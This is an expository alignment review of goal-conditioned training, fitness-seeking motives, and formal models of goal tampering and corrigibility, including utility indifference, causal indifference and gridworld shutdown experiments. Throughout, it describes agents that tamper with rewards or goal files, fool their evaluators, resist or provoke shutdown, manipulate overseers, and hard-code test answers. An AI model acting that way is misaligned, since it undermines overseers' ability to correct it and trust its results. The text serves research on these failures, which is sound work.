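In goal-conditioned training, the goal changes between tasks, but reward consistently goes with meeting the goal and with getting a good score from whatever judged the attempt. An agent with a drive towards either of these would earn high reward on every task, and training would strengthen that drive in every successful episode. Training would strengthen a drive towards one particular goal only when that goal came up, and in XLand the same goal may never come up twice.

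Several researchers have concluded that varied training favours a general drive. They differ on what it would be a drive towards.

### What survives a change of task

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a model that developers pretrain on large amounts of data and then train with human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks. All else equal, they expect such a model to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. They use "goal" to mean an outcome that the model steers towards by predicting which behaviour will bring it about.

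Training on a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations, but some remain. Many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce a goal of acquiring them across almost all tasks. Supervisors with false beliefs may reward answers that fit those beliefs, which reinforces being convincing on any subject. An agent can also learn goals about the feedback process itself, such as maximising the number the supervisor records.

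Ngo and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They suggest that it had learned some representation of obedience that worked across languages, and that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal restricted to English. An agent that valued satisfying its goals as such would behave this way. But an agent that came to want the specific thing requested in each new instruction would need the same general ability to understand instructions, so the French results are compatible with either kind of agent.

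Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, look for the common factor in what happens after a goal is met. They compare an AI that earns reward for meeting many kinds of goals to a bear cub that is taught tricks with fish. Once the cub is a full-grown grizzly, it may realise that it can take the fish, and it then has no reason to do tricks. A simple agent may only associate reward with doing what the goal says, but a smarter one that understands its training may notice that every success put a high value into a location in a computer's memory. If it could write to that location, it could collect the maximum reward at every step without doing any of the tasks. It wouldn't need to have practised this during training, because it could reinterpret its past rewards later, when it knew more about computers.

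The bear example makes this argument more persuasive than it should be. Bears like fish before anyone trains them, and the trainer relies on that. The agent in the argument is likewise "reward-motivated" from the start. The claim that tampering is the correct generalisation rests on a theoretical result about which policy earns the most reward in the long run. Turner's argument was that training may not produce an agent that wants reward. An agent that wants its goal satisfied has no reason to tamper with the memory location, because storing a large number there doesn't put the cube on the grey floor.

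Still, the example exposes a gap in the common-factor argument. In a successful episode, the agent meets its goal and may recognise that it has done so, a scorer registers the success, a number goes into memory, and the algorithm updates the network. All of these can recur in every task, so we can't tell from consistency alone which of them an agent will come to care about.

### The behavioral selection model

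Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research offer a way to compare such candidates in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Their model tracks cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A pattern can be a habit, such as grabbing trash when it is in view, or a motivation, which favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. A pattern has influence to the extent that the agent would act differently without it, and training raises or lowers this influence according to the behaviour the pattern produces. The model predicts that a pattern will gain influence if its own behaviour causes it to do so.

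To work out which patterns these are, they draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate the work. In simplified form, the graph is:

$$\text{actions} \to \left\{\begin{array}{l}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward model's score}\end{array}\right\} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{later consequences}$$

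To use the graph, one picks a motivation, identifies the outcome an agent with that motivation would pursue, and asks whether being good at producing that outcome would also raise the agent's reward. An agent that only wants to pass tests earns a good deal of reward but misses some because it ignores the reward model. An agent that wants reward earns all of it. So does an agent that wants power years from now, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, provided it understands that doing well in training is how it gets deployed. What they call a kludge, a mixture of narrower motives with one for each source of reward, can also earn the maximum if the motives have the right strengths.

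Some effects of the reward play no part in training, such as a copy that the system writes to a log file. An agent that wants a high number in the log will normally write code that passes the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens this desire. If the agent learns to edit the log directly, the edit raises the logged number but does not increase the agent's influence. The motive's fitness therefore depends on what the agent can do.

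Goal satisfaction is easy to place on a graph like this. In XLand, wanting to satisfy the goal is as fit as wanting reward. For the coding agent, doing what the user asked causes most tests to pass, but some tests may be wrong and the reward model may also reward other things. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that when the reward is flawed, the motives developers intend, such as following instructions, are generally not the fittest.

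Which motive an agent ends up with depends on more than fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which evidence revises a prior probability. The evidence is how well a motive's behaviour does in training, and the prior covers everything else that makes the motive likely, including what the network learned in pretraining and how simply it can represent the motive. They think many current models finish training without adopting kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded because they never happened to try them.

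They also mention a counting argument, that schemers may be likely because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. By the same reasoning, an agent would be unlikely to value satisfying its goals as such, since that is only one motive. One commenter objected that such counts prove nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn, and this objection applies equally to the count against valuing satisfaction.

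The model also leaves out reflection, a larger omission that *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges. An agent that thinks about its own aims may revise them, and this might shape its motives more than selection does.

### Fitness-seekers

If the argument makes reward-seeking plausible, it makes some similar motives plausible too. Redwood Research calls an agent a fitness-seeker if it wants influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward, for its own sake. The table compares valuing satisfaction with several of these motives and with two that only resemble them.

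| Motive | What the agent wants | When it departs from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high reward for the current attempt | When the scorer is wrong or the agent can control it |
| Return on the action | Strong reinforcement of the action it is taking now | As above, and when one action can gain at the expense of others |
| Influence in deployment | To be what developers select and use | When following the instruction would get it removed |
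| A rough sense of scoring well | To do well by whatever seems to count | When what seems to count differs from what the user meant |
| Helpfulness with a mistaken belief | To do what the user wants, which it takes to be whatever earns reward | When the two differ, until someone corrects the belief |
| Satisfaction as such | To meet the goal input, whatever it says | When it can replace the goal with an easier one, if it counts whichever goal is in force |

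The first two motives lead to the same behaviour when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models. The third can outlast them. In the kind of honest test described earlier, an agent that wanted influence would refuse the extra reward so that developers would keep the agent.

Redwood Research finds fitness-seeking plausible because it is one simple aim that applies to every task and needs no reasoning about a distant future. Valuing goal satisfaction has the same features. But training favors it as strongly as wanting reward only when the scorer accurately judges whether the goal was satisfied, so whether it counts as fitness-seeking depends on the training environment as well as on the agent.

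The helpful agent with a mistaken belief is the most similar one on the list. Redwood Research expects it to act mostly like a reward-seeker, but to be more inclined to behave well if convinced that the user wanted something else. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how such an agent might arise. Suppose an agent that wants to help loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might then teach it that the developers like hard-coded answers, without changing its desire to help. Its behaviour would change in the same way as if it had started to care about the grader.

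Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) claims that misbehaviour in current models, such as hard-coding test answers and playing down problems, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It also says the misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, which would fit a mixture of motives at least as well as any single motive in the table.

### Satisfying the instruction or the grader

When a grader always agrees with the instruction, reward doesn't favour following the instruction over pleasing the grader. Which goal the agent learns may then depend on which the network can represent more easily. That favours the instruction for an XLand agent, which never encounters a scorer. It may also favour the instruction for a language model, which knows about graders but usually sees only the instruction. To please the grader, the model must work out what the instruction asks and then guess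 what the grader will check. If the grader is accurate, that guess never earns extra reward. Redwood Research argues that a schemer's unused reasoning might weaken in training, and the habit of guessing what an accurate grader will check could weaken in the same way.

Grading errors make it useful to guess how the grader will judge an answer, but only if the agent can predict those errors. A grader that fails one answer in fifty at random lowers every agent's reward equally. A grader that reliably passes long answers, or rejects correct code because of one faulty test, gives more reward to an agent that knows this. The pressure towards satisfying the grader should therefore grow with the share of tasks on which its errors are predictable.

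Developers also select models a second time, by testing them on checks kept out of training and discarding or retraining those that behave badly. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a strict reward-seeker is then no longer the fittest agent, because it may give itself away. The second selection favors agents that satisfy the instruction, but it also favors agents that can tell what the developers are looking for.

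An agent could also miss the goal while caring about something that went with reward every time. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "wireheader", which cares about patterns in its own internal activity that accompanied success, somewhat as people care about pleasant feelings. The goal-conditioned version would value its own judgement that the goal holds. In XLand, such an agent would be content with a misleading view of the cube, and ordinary training would rarely distinguish it from one that wanted the cube in place.

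### A patchwork of habits

The main objection to all of these general drives is that they save the network very little, because it still has to learn the skills for each task. Suppose a general drive takes $d$ units of the network's capacity and saves $s$ units on each of $N$ tasks. It pays for itself only if

$$N s > d$$

If the skills already account for nearly all of the agent's performance, $s$ is close to zero, and even a large number of tasks might not be enough. A collection of separate habits would then fit training just as well. It might also respond faster, since the agent wouldn't have to reason about what it wants. Large networks can store special cases, as language models do when they recite passages of their training text word for word.

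Mallen and Shlegeris reply that on a task the network hasn't mastered, it has no suitable habit yet but may already know which actions would work. A general drive can use that knowledge to earn reward, which strengthens the drive. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns as well as particular texts because a general pattern helps predict many texts and so receives more of the updates.

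The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the network starts out using a general drive on a small share $p_0$ of attempts, and that the drive earns $\Delta$ more reward than local skill. Suppose also that each update on one task has a fraction $c$ of its effect on every other task. If $\Delta$ stayed fixed and all $N$ tasks were alike, the training needed before the network used the drive half the time would be roughly

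$$T \approx \frac{1}{p_0\,\Delta\,\bigl(1+(N-1)c\bigr)}$$

in units set by the learning rate. With $p_0 = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, a single task takes about 10,000 units. With 200 tasks and $c = 0.5$, it takes about 100.

In practice $\Delta$ shrinks as the local skills improve, so the drive has to win before they improve too much. In the post's simulations, which ran to 10,000 tasks, a rarer drive needed more tasks to win, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This again assumes that the drive helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The post also treats learning to do the task and learning to do it for the sake of reward as unconnected. Its author thinks this is probably unrealistic, and that the drive would win more easily if it could use the local skills.

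The reply has a weakness that matters more for satisfaction than for reward. One commenter on the post observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and it isn't a motive. An agent that forms a new want from each goal would also have the abilities that help on an unfamiliar goal, such as predicting which states would meet it. Unfamiliar tasks are therefore a good argument against a pure patchwork, but they don't favour valuing satisfaction over caring about each goal's content. A drive to please the grader could contribute something beyond these abilities, because when an instruction is vague, it leads the agent to consider what the grader is likely to check.

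### Variety, novelty and visible graders

Those who expect a general drive think it will become more common as the number of different tasks grows. Those who expect a patchwork can answer that the number of kinds of reward function matters more than the number of goals. Developers might use only a few kinds, such as test scripts and a single reward model. A model could then learn one motive for each, perhaps "make the tests pass" and "sound agreeable", and do well on thousands of different prompts. XLand has an enormous variety of goals but scores them all in one way, so a single general procedure for reading the formulas that specify them could be enough.

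The general drive should keep its advantage if developers keep introducing tasks on which the network has no habits. If they train for a long time on the same tasks, the habits have time to catch up. Redwood Research adds that a fitness-seeker should adapt to a new scoring rule after very little training, because it mainly has to update its beliefs about what earns reward. It might even adapt when developers only describe the rule in the prompt. A patchwork would need practice under the new rule.

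Whether the agent can see its grader affects which general drive the common-factor argument predicts. A test script in the agent's working folder makes the grader easy to think about, and if the script has flaws that the agent can predict, thinking about it helps the agent score higher. The argument then points towards a drive aimed at the grader. With hidden, accurate graders, it points towards satisfaction or goal content instead. On the patchwork view, a visible script is one more cue, so an agent might learn to read test files wherever it finds them and do nothing comparable on tasks without any.

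Both views may understate the role of chance. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. Two models trained on the same tasks could therefore acquire different motives if pretraining made them likely to try different strategies first.

*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that would test part of this. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps a language model, and fine-tune the model so that it starts with some tendency to reason this way. They would train it on each task alone and then on increasingly large sets of tasks, measuring how well the tendency and the skills carry over to tasks left out of training. If the argument for a general drive is right, a weaker initial tendency should be enough as the sets grow.

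## Formal models of an agent that can change its own goal

Training on many goals might give an agent a general drive to satisfy them. Whether such an agent would swap a hard goal for an easy one depends on which goal it values satisfying if the goal changes partway through an attempt. Several theorists have dropped the usual assumption that no action can change the goal. They treat the goal as part of the world, like the position of a cube, and work out the best plan for agents with different objectives.

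### Three ways to count success

Suppose an agent reads its goal from a file that it can edit. The file says to put a purple cube on the top shelf of a rack, and the agent succeeds at this with probability 0.4. If it first edited the file to allow any shelf, it would succeed with probability 0.95, but editing carries a penalty of 0.1, on a scale where success is worth 1. After the edit, the agent would use the handiest shelf, which would be the top one with probability 0.05. Like goal-conditioned policies, the agent always works towards the goal that is in the file at the time, but how it values a plan beforehand can vary.

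Let $g_0$ be the goal at the start, $g_T$ the goal in force at the last step, and $s_T$ the state at that step. Let $V(g)$ be the probability that the agent meets goal $g$ when it pursues $g$. Leaving aside the cost of editing, three possible objectives are

$$U_{\text{latest}} = f_{g_T}(s_T), \qquad U_{\text{original}} = f_{g_0}(s_T), \qquad U_{\text{compensated}} = f_{g_T}(s_T) + V(g_0) - V(g_T)$$

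A latest-goal agent judges success by whichever goal it has at the end. This is the form of valuing satisfaction as such that gives an agent a reason to change its goal. An original-goal agent judges success by the goal it started with, either because it cares about the cube or because it wants to satisfy the goal it was first given. A compensated agent judges success by the latest goal, but changing its goal also adds a positive or negative adjustment to its score that cancels the resulting difference in its chances of success. Here the adjustment is $0.4 - 0.95 = -0.55$.

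| Agent | Keeps the hard goal | Edits the file itself | Someone else edits the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-goal | 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Original-goal | 0.4 | 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compensated | 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4 |

The latest-goal agent edits the file, and would accept any penalty below 0.55 to do so. The original-goal agent leaves the file alone and would accept a penalty of up to 0.35 to stop anyone else from editing it, since an edit would cut its chance of getting the cube onto the top shelf from 0.4 to 0.05. The compensated agent gains nothing by editing the file and doesn't care whether someone else edits it.

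The latest-goal agent is no easier to correct than the original-goal agent. If a user wanted to replace its goal with one it could meet only 20 per cent of the time, it would accept a penalty of up to 0.2 to prevent the change. It welcomes easier goals and resists harder ones, while the compensated agent is indifferent to both.

### Tracing the incentive to tamper

The latest-goal agent closely resembles agents that maximise observed reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) gave the reward function an adjustable parameter $\Theta_t$, so that the reward at step $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, and asked when an agent would have a reason to influence $\Theta$. A goal-conditioned reward $r(s,g)$ has the same form, with the goal input as the parameter.

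Their tool is the causal influence diagram, which has a node for every decision, state and reward, and arrows from causes to effects. Influencing some variable can be a means to reward only if the arrows lead from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to a reward. For an agent that maximises the reward it will observe, there is such a path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The action $A_1$ can change the parameter $\Theta_2$, which helps determine the reward $R_2$. A path from the action through the parameter to the reward means that tampering may increase reward, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the effect along an arrow can be zero. Without such a path, the agent cannot gain reward by tampering, however capable it is.

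They illustrate this with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds, but the parameters start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent walks over a square that represents the user, the parameters change to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares each flip one parameter between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Similarly, a latest-goal agent would choose the goal it could best meet in its surroundings.

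One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code, is to have the agent score all imagined futures with the reward function it has when it decides. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. This agent corresponds to the original-goal agent, because the starting goal is still in force when the agent decides whether to edit it.

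The remedy comes in two versions, because an agent whose reward function changes will later act differently. One version takes this into account when it plans. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it avoids both the user and the parameter squares and goes on gathering rocks, because a correction would make its future self stop. The path that gives it this reason runs through its own later action:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

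The other version plans as if it would keep pursuing its current reward function whatever happened to the parameter. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so the agent has no reason to protect or change the reward function. It doesn't avoid the user, and it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. In the cube example, an agent that plans this way assigns the same values as the compensated agent. Editing the file is worth $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, and someone else's edit leaves the value at 0.4, because the agent imagines that it will keep trying for the top shelf.

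Ordinary learning algorithms may tend towards one version or the other. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available next, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. If people often interrupt an agent in a certain place, SARSA can learn to avoid that place, but Q-learning doesn't, because its estimates assume that the best action is always available. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, credits this result to Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same contrast could extend to changes in the reward function.

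All of these results depend on assumptions, one of which bears directly on valuing satisfaction. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is "state-based", meaning that the reward for a future moment depends on the state at that moment and not on the reward function then in force. If the goal input plays the part of $\Theta$, this assumption allows a reward for the cube's position but excludes a reward for meeting whichever goal the agent has at that moment. An agent with the excluded kind of reward could score the future with its present reward function and still want to edit its goal, because that function favours futures with easy goals.

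The other two assumptions are that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the world and that it reveals nothing about how the world will develop. Both can fail in practice. If people can read the agent's goal, for instance, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### Learning what the goal should be

An agent can also treat the goal it receives as evidence of what someone wants. Everitt and colleagues describe a "direct learning" agent, which tries to maximise the reward function its designers intended and uses the information they provide to infer it. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user's square as soon as it can and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to edit its own goal file, because it would learn nothing from the edit about what the user wants.

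Another design scores the agent by the goal that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. If the user would not have touched the file in that case, the agent's own edit is worth $0.05 - 0.1 = -0.05$, as it is for the original-goal agent. If the user would have changed the goal to "any shelf", the agent adopts the new goal and can expect 0.95. The agent therefore accepts easier goals from the user but cannot create them by editing the file itself.

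Both designs have drawbacks. An agent that learns from the user may go too far to get information, for example by forcibly interrogating the user. It may also ignore a real correction if its model of the user is wrong. The agent that relies on a harmless policy may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

### Deceiving the judge

An agent whose goal stays fixed can still corrupt the information used to judge its success. In a second version of the gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, much like sticking a small picture to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal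 area.

Sticking a fake diamond to the camera lens is a form of evaluator tampering, and the original-goal agent may do it if it counts an image that looks right as success. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. If the agent remembers sticking the fake diamond to its lens, it doesn't believe there is a diamond in the goal area. The reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent must sometimes get evidence about whether the task is done.

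An agent has less reason to fool the camera used to judge it if it also needs that camera to find its way around than if the judge has a separate camera, as a grader usually does.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

The compensated agent comes from research on how to switch off a powerful system. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI with goals of its own would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

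*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents a small model of the problem in which an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent should do its normal task unless they press the button, in which case it should shut down. It should not try to cause or prevent the press, and it should build only successors that also obey the button. Holtman (2019) more generally calls an agent corrigible if, after it has started running, it won't resist authorised attempts to change its utility function, the measure of value that it maximises.

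In the model, the agent gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff $c$ if someone does and it shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will pay to prevent the press if $c$ is too low and will pay to cause it if $c$ is too high. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 0.4 and there is an even chance of a press. By spending 0.1 of the value of its ordinary work, the agent can lower the chance of a press to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The values of its three options are

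$$\begin{aligned}
\text{leave the button alone:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5c = 0.2 + 0.5c\\
\text{make a press unlikely:}\quad & 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1c = 0.27 + 0.1c\\
\text{make a press likely:}\quad & 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9c = 0.03 + 0.9c
\end{aligned}$$

The agent does better by preventing the press than by leaving the button alone when $c$ is below 0.175, and better by causing the press when $c$ is above 0.425. If a press changes the agent's goal to "any shelf" instead of shutting it down, the original-goal agent has $c = 0.05$ and tries to prevent the press, while the latest-goal agent has $c = 0.95$ and tries to cause it. Setting $c = 0.4$, the value of the unpressed case, removes the incentives to prevent or cause the press.

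Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with too high a payoff for shutdown might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press the shutdown button. A latest-goal agent could likewise get an easier goal without editing the file, by failing conspicuously or exaggerating the difficulty until the user relaxes the goal.

Utility indifference generalises the balanced payoff by calculating the payment when the goal changes. This prevents the agent from caring about the change itself, but it introduces another problem, which Arbital attributes to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. If $g'$ is the new goal, the total after a change is

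$$V(g') + \bigl[V(g_0) - V(g')\bigr] = V(g_0)$$

The compensated agent doesn't care how well it will do after its goal changes, because its chances under the new goal cancel out. Suppose it could take the lower shelves apart and use the wood to steady the top one, which would raise its chance of reaching the top shelf from 0.4 to 0.41. Its chance of meeting the any-shelf goal would fall from 0.95 to 0.41, because only the top shelf would be left. The agent would take the lower shelves apart for the extra 0.01, even if it knew the user was about to ask for any shelf.

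The same reasoning applies to the machinery that lets the user change the goal. An agent that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep a shutdown function, because the compensating utility makes up for any disaster that follows from losing it. Fixing the compensation in advance doesn't help, because the agent would then disapprove of its later selves, which would calculate a different amount. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds that a utility-indifferent agent needn't maintain equipment used only for shutdown or make sure it receives the right instruction, and may build helpers that don't obey.

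Another way to make the agent indifferent to the change is to give each case a fixed weight, regardless of its actual probability. Arbital shows that an agent could exploit this by linking the change to bad luck. With weights of 0.75 for keeping the original goal and 0.25 for changing to the easy one, an honest attempt is worth $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.5375$. If the agent instead tries for the top shelf first and changes its goal only if it fails, it has succeeded in every case where it keeps its goal. The plan therefore appears to be worth $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.9875$, ignoring the cost of editing. The cube still reaches the top shelf on the first attempt only 40 per cent of the time.

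### Causal indifference

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids both exploits. The agent plans as if someone outside its influence set the instruction. In the notation of Carey and Everitt, $H = 1$ means that the human lets the agent continue, $H = 0$ means that the human asks for the change, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

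Here $R^N$ is the reward for the normal task, $R^S$ is the reward for complying with the request, and "do" means that the value is fixed from outside, so the instruction doesn't depend on what the agent has done. In the cube example, taking the lower shelves apart scores $0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82$ and leaving them up scores $0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35$, so the agent leaves them up and stays ready for both goals. Changing the goal only after a failure gains nothing either, because "do" makes the change independent of the failure.

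Indifference gives an agent no reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which a person wants the system shut down half the time and reliably asks for this unless the system has manipulated them. Manipulation earns the system a little extra reward. Utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents both manipulate the person and then obey their instructions, but the manipulated person sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they want it. The expected value to the person is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system shuts down.

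Carey and Everitt prove that either method can guarantee safe behaviour, assuming that an indifferent agent leaves the human able to tell when to stop it. They also propose adding this as an explicit constraint on the agent. Applying the constraint directly requires knowing the human's real values, and they acknowledge that someone who knew those could simply build an agent to pursue them. Arbital raises the suspicion that an agent using causal indifference might assign almost no probability to the world it is actually in, because it ignores real connections between the instruction and everything else.

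### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) presents a method for turning almost any goal into one under which the agent accepts changes to its goal. The framework defines a goal as a reward function and a discount factor. Each state has a goal component, which records what the agent is currently optimising, and an environment component, which covers everything else.

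Hudson also gives a precise test for goal tampering. It compares the agent's best actions before and after capping the value of any future in which the goal has changed at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent a reason to tamper. For the latest-goal agent, editing the file is worth 0.85 without the cap. With the goal preserved, editing would only subtract 0.1 from the expected value, leaving $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. The cap therefore lowers the value of editing to 0.3, below the 0.4 for leaving the file alone, so the best action changes and the agent counts as a tamperer. The cap changes nothing for the original-goal and compensated agents.

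The transformation has three steps. First, it lets the agent refuse any change without penalty, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to block a change in some other way. Second, it gives each action an immediate reward equal to the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all changes. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Third, it adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting changes.

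Suppose the original goal is to put the cube on the top shelf, and the user will certainly change the goal to "any shelf" unless the agent refuses or blocks the change. Blocking carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelf, refuse the change | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go to the shelf, accept the change | 0.05 | 0.4 + δ |
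| Block the change first, then refuse | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Block the change first, then accept | 0.3 | 0.3 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses the change, or blocks it if refusing is impossible. After the transformation, its best choice is to go straight to the shelf and accept the change. Hudson proves that the transformation works in general and doesn't reduce performance before the first request for a change. The proof assumes that an action has essentially the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, which would be false if people treated the agent differently because of its goal. The transformation also doesn't deter an agent from blocking changes in ways that have no downside for it.

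A second theorem concerns tampering by the agent itself. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so an action that changes the goal or its evaluation comes too late to affect that reward. This protection holds even if the agent has learned a somewhat different goal from the intended one, as long as the two agree wherever the intended goal is in force.

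### Whether "satisfy the current goal" is covered

The theorems apply only to goals that Hudson calls basic, meaning that their reward doesn't depend on the goal component of the state. "Put the cube on the top shelf" is basic. Whether "satisfy whatever goal is current" is basic depends on where we put the goal input in the model.

If the goal input belongs to the goal component, the aim is not basic, because the same arrangement of cubes earns a reward under one goal and none under another. The theorems therefore don't apply to it. The state-based assumption of Everitt and colleagues excludes the same case.

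If the goal input is in a file, we can instead put it in the environment component. The agent's goal in Hudson's sense is then the fixed rule "satisfy the goal written in the file", which is basic, so the theorems apply. But they protect only the developer's ability to replace that rule, not the file. Editing the file is an ordinary action worth 0.85 under the rule, and leaving it alone is worth 0.4. The transformation preserves this ranking, so the transformed agent edits the file, and it would still have reason to stop a user from writing a harder goal there.

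To prevent this with the transformation, a designer would have to start from a rule about the original instruction or the instruction the user would endorse. The transformation makes an agent willing to accept a new rule, but the designer must still choose a rule that doesn't favour easy goals.

### The gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks. In one gridworld, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile shut it down with 90 per cent probability. One tile represented a legitimate shutdown request and the other an illegitimate one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, but was meant to disable only the illegitimate one and accept the legitimate request. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of tests when both tiles were active and in 92 per cent when only the legitimate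 one was, close to the maximum possible. Standard agents accepted it in 6 and 8 per cent of tests, respectively.

Forbidding refusal led the agents to disable the legitimate tile instead, as the theory predicts. They went out of their way to do so in 63 per cent of tests when both tiles were active, and in 80 per cent when only the legitimate one was.

In the other gridworld, agents earned reward for picking any fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, standard agents accepted the change in about 5 per cent of cases and transformed agents in 98 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per test on average, against 7.8 for standard agents, and they collected less ripe fruit. A large bonus for accepting changes worked about as well as the transformation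 when fruit was plentiful. When it was scarce, acceptance fell to 74 per cent with the bonus and 95 per cent with the transformation.

Both experiments tested whether agents accept or resist correction from outside. Neither let an agent replace its goal with an easier one, so they provide no evidence about whether agents prefer easy goals. Hudson also found that describing a transformed goal in a prompt made language models much less likely to disable a monitor.

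### Optimal agents and trained agents

The theorems describe optimal behaviour for a given objective, and a trained network may fall well short of it. In Hudson's first gridworld, for example, some agents received a reward of 128 for shutting down on request and 32 for reaching the target. An optimal agent would have accepted every request and stepped back onto the tile until one came. The trained agents accepted shutdown in only 9 per cent of tests and otherwise mostly walked on to the target. Their training had begun with examples of agents refusing shutdown, and they seem to have kept that behaviour.

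A latest-goal agent could also leave its goal file alone out of habit, though agents have changed their goals in some experiments where they could.

The theorems also take the objective as given. Ordinary goal-conditioned training can't select among the three objectives, because they coincide whenever the goal stays fixed.

Hudson suggests that a goal that depends only on the environment might be the natural default, since an agent would need a separate training signal to care about its future goals. This would favour the original-goal agent. The suggestion is less convincing for a network that receives a goal input at every step, because training has already taught it to evaluate states against the current input. Evaluating a predicted state against a predicted input would be a small extension, but the theorems do not show whether a network would make it.

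If goals sometimes changed during an episode, training could select among the objectives, but the result would depend on which goal the trainer used to compute reward. If the trainer computed reward from the edited file, an agent that edits would average 0.85 and one that doesn't would get 0.4, so training would favor editing. If the trainer used a saved copy of the original goal, editing would earn −0.05, and training would favor leaving the file alone. If only the user could change the goal, and the trainer computed reward from the new one, training would discourage agents from continuing to pursue the old goal. It would still not distinguish a latest-goal agent from a compensated one, because neither could have changed the goal itself.

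## Experiments in which agents choose goals or can alter them

An XLand agent can't swap one goal for another, but many XLand goals give it a choice. For example, "Put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere, or put it on the orange floor" is met if the agent achieves either part. These choices reveal very little about whether agents prefer easy goals, because of how both the goals and the network work.

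### Choosing between the options of one goal

Write $\hat g_1, \dots, \hat g_k$ for the options of a goal $g$, each treated as a goal of its own, and $V^*(g)$ for the most reward that any behaviour can be expected to earn on $g$. Stooke and colleagues prove that

$$V^*(g) \;\ge\; \max_i V^*(\hat g_i)$$

so a goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option. At every step, the reward for the whole goal is the maximum of the rewards for its options, so any behaviour earns at least as much on the whole goal as on any one option. That includes the behaviour that is best for the best option.

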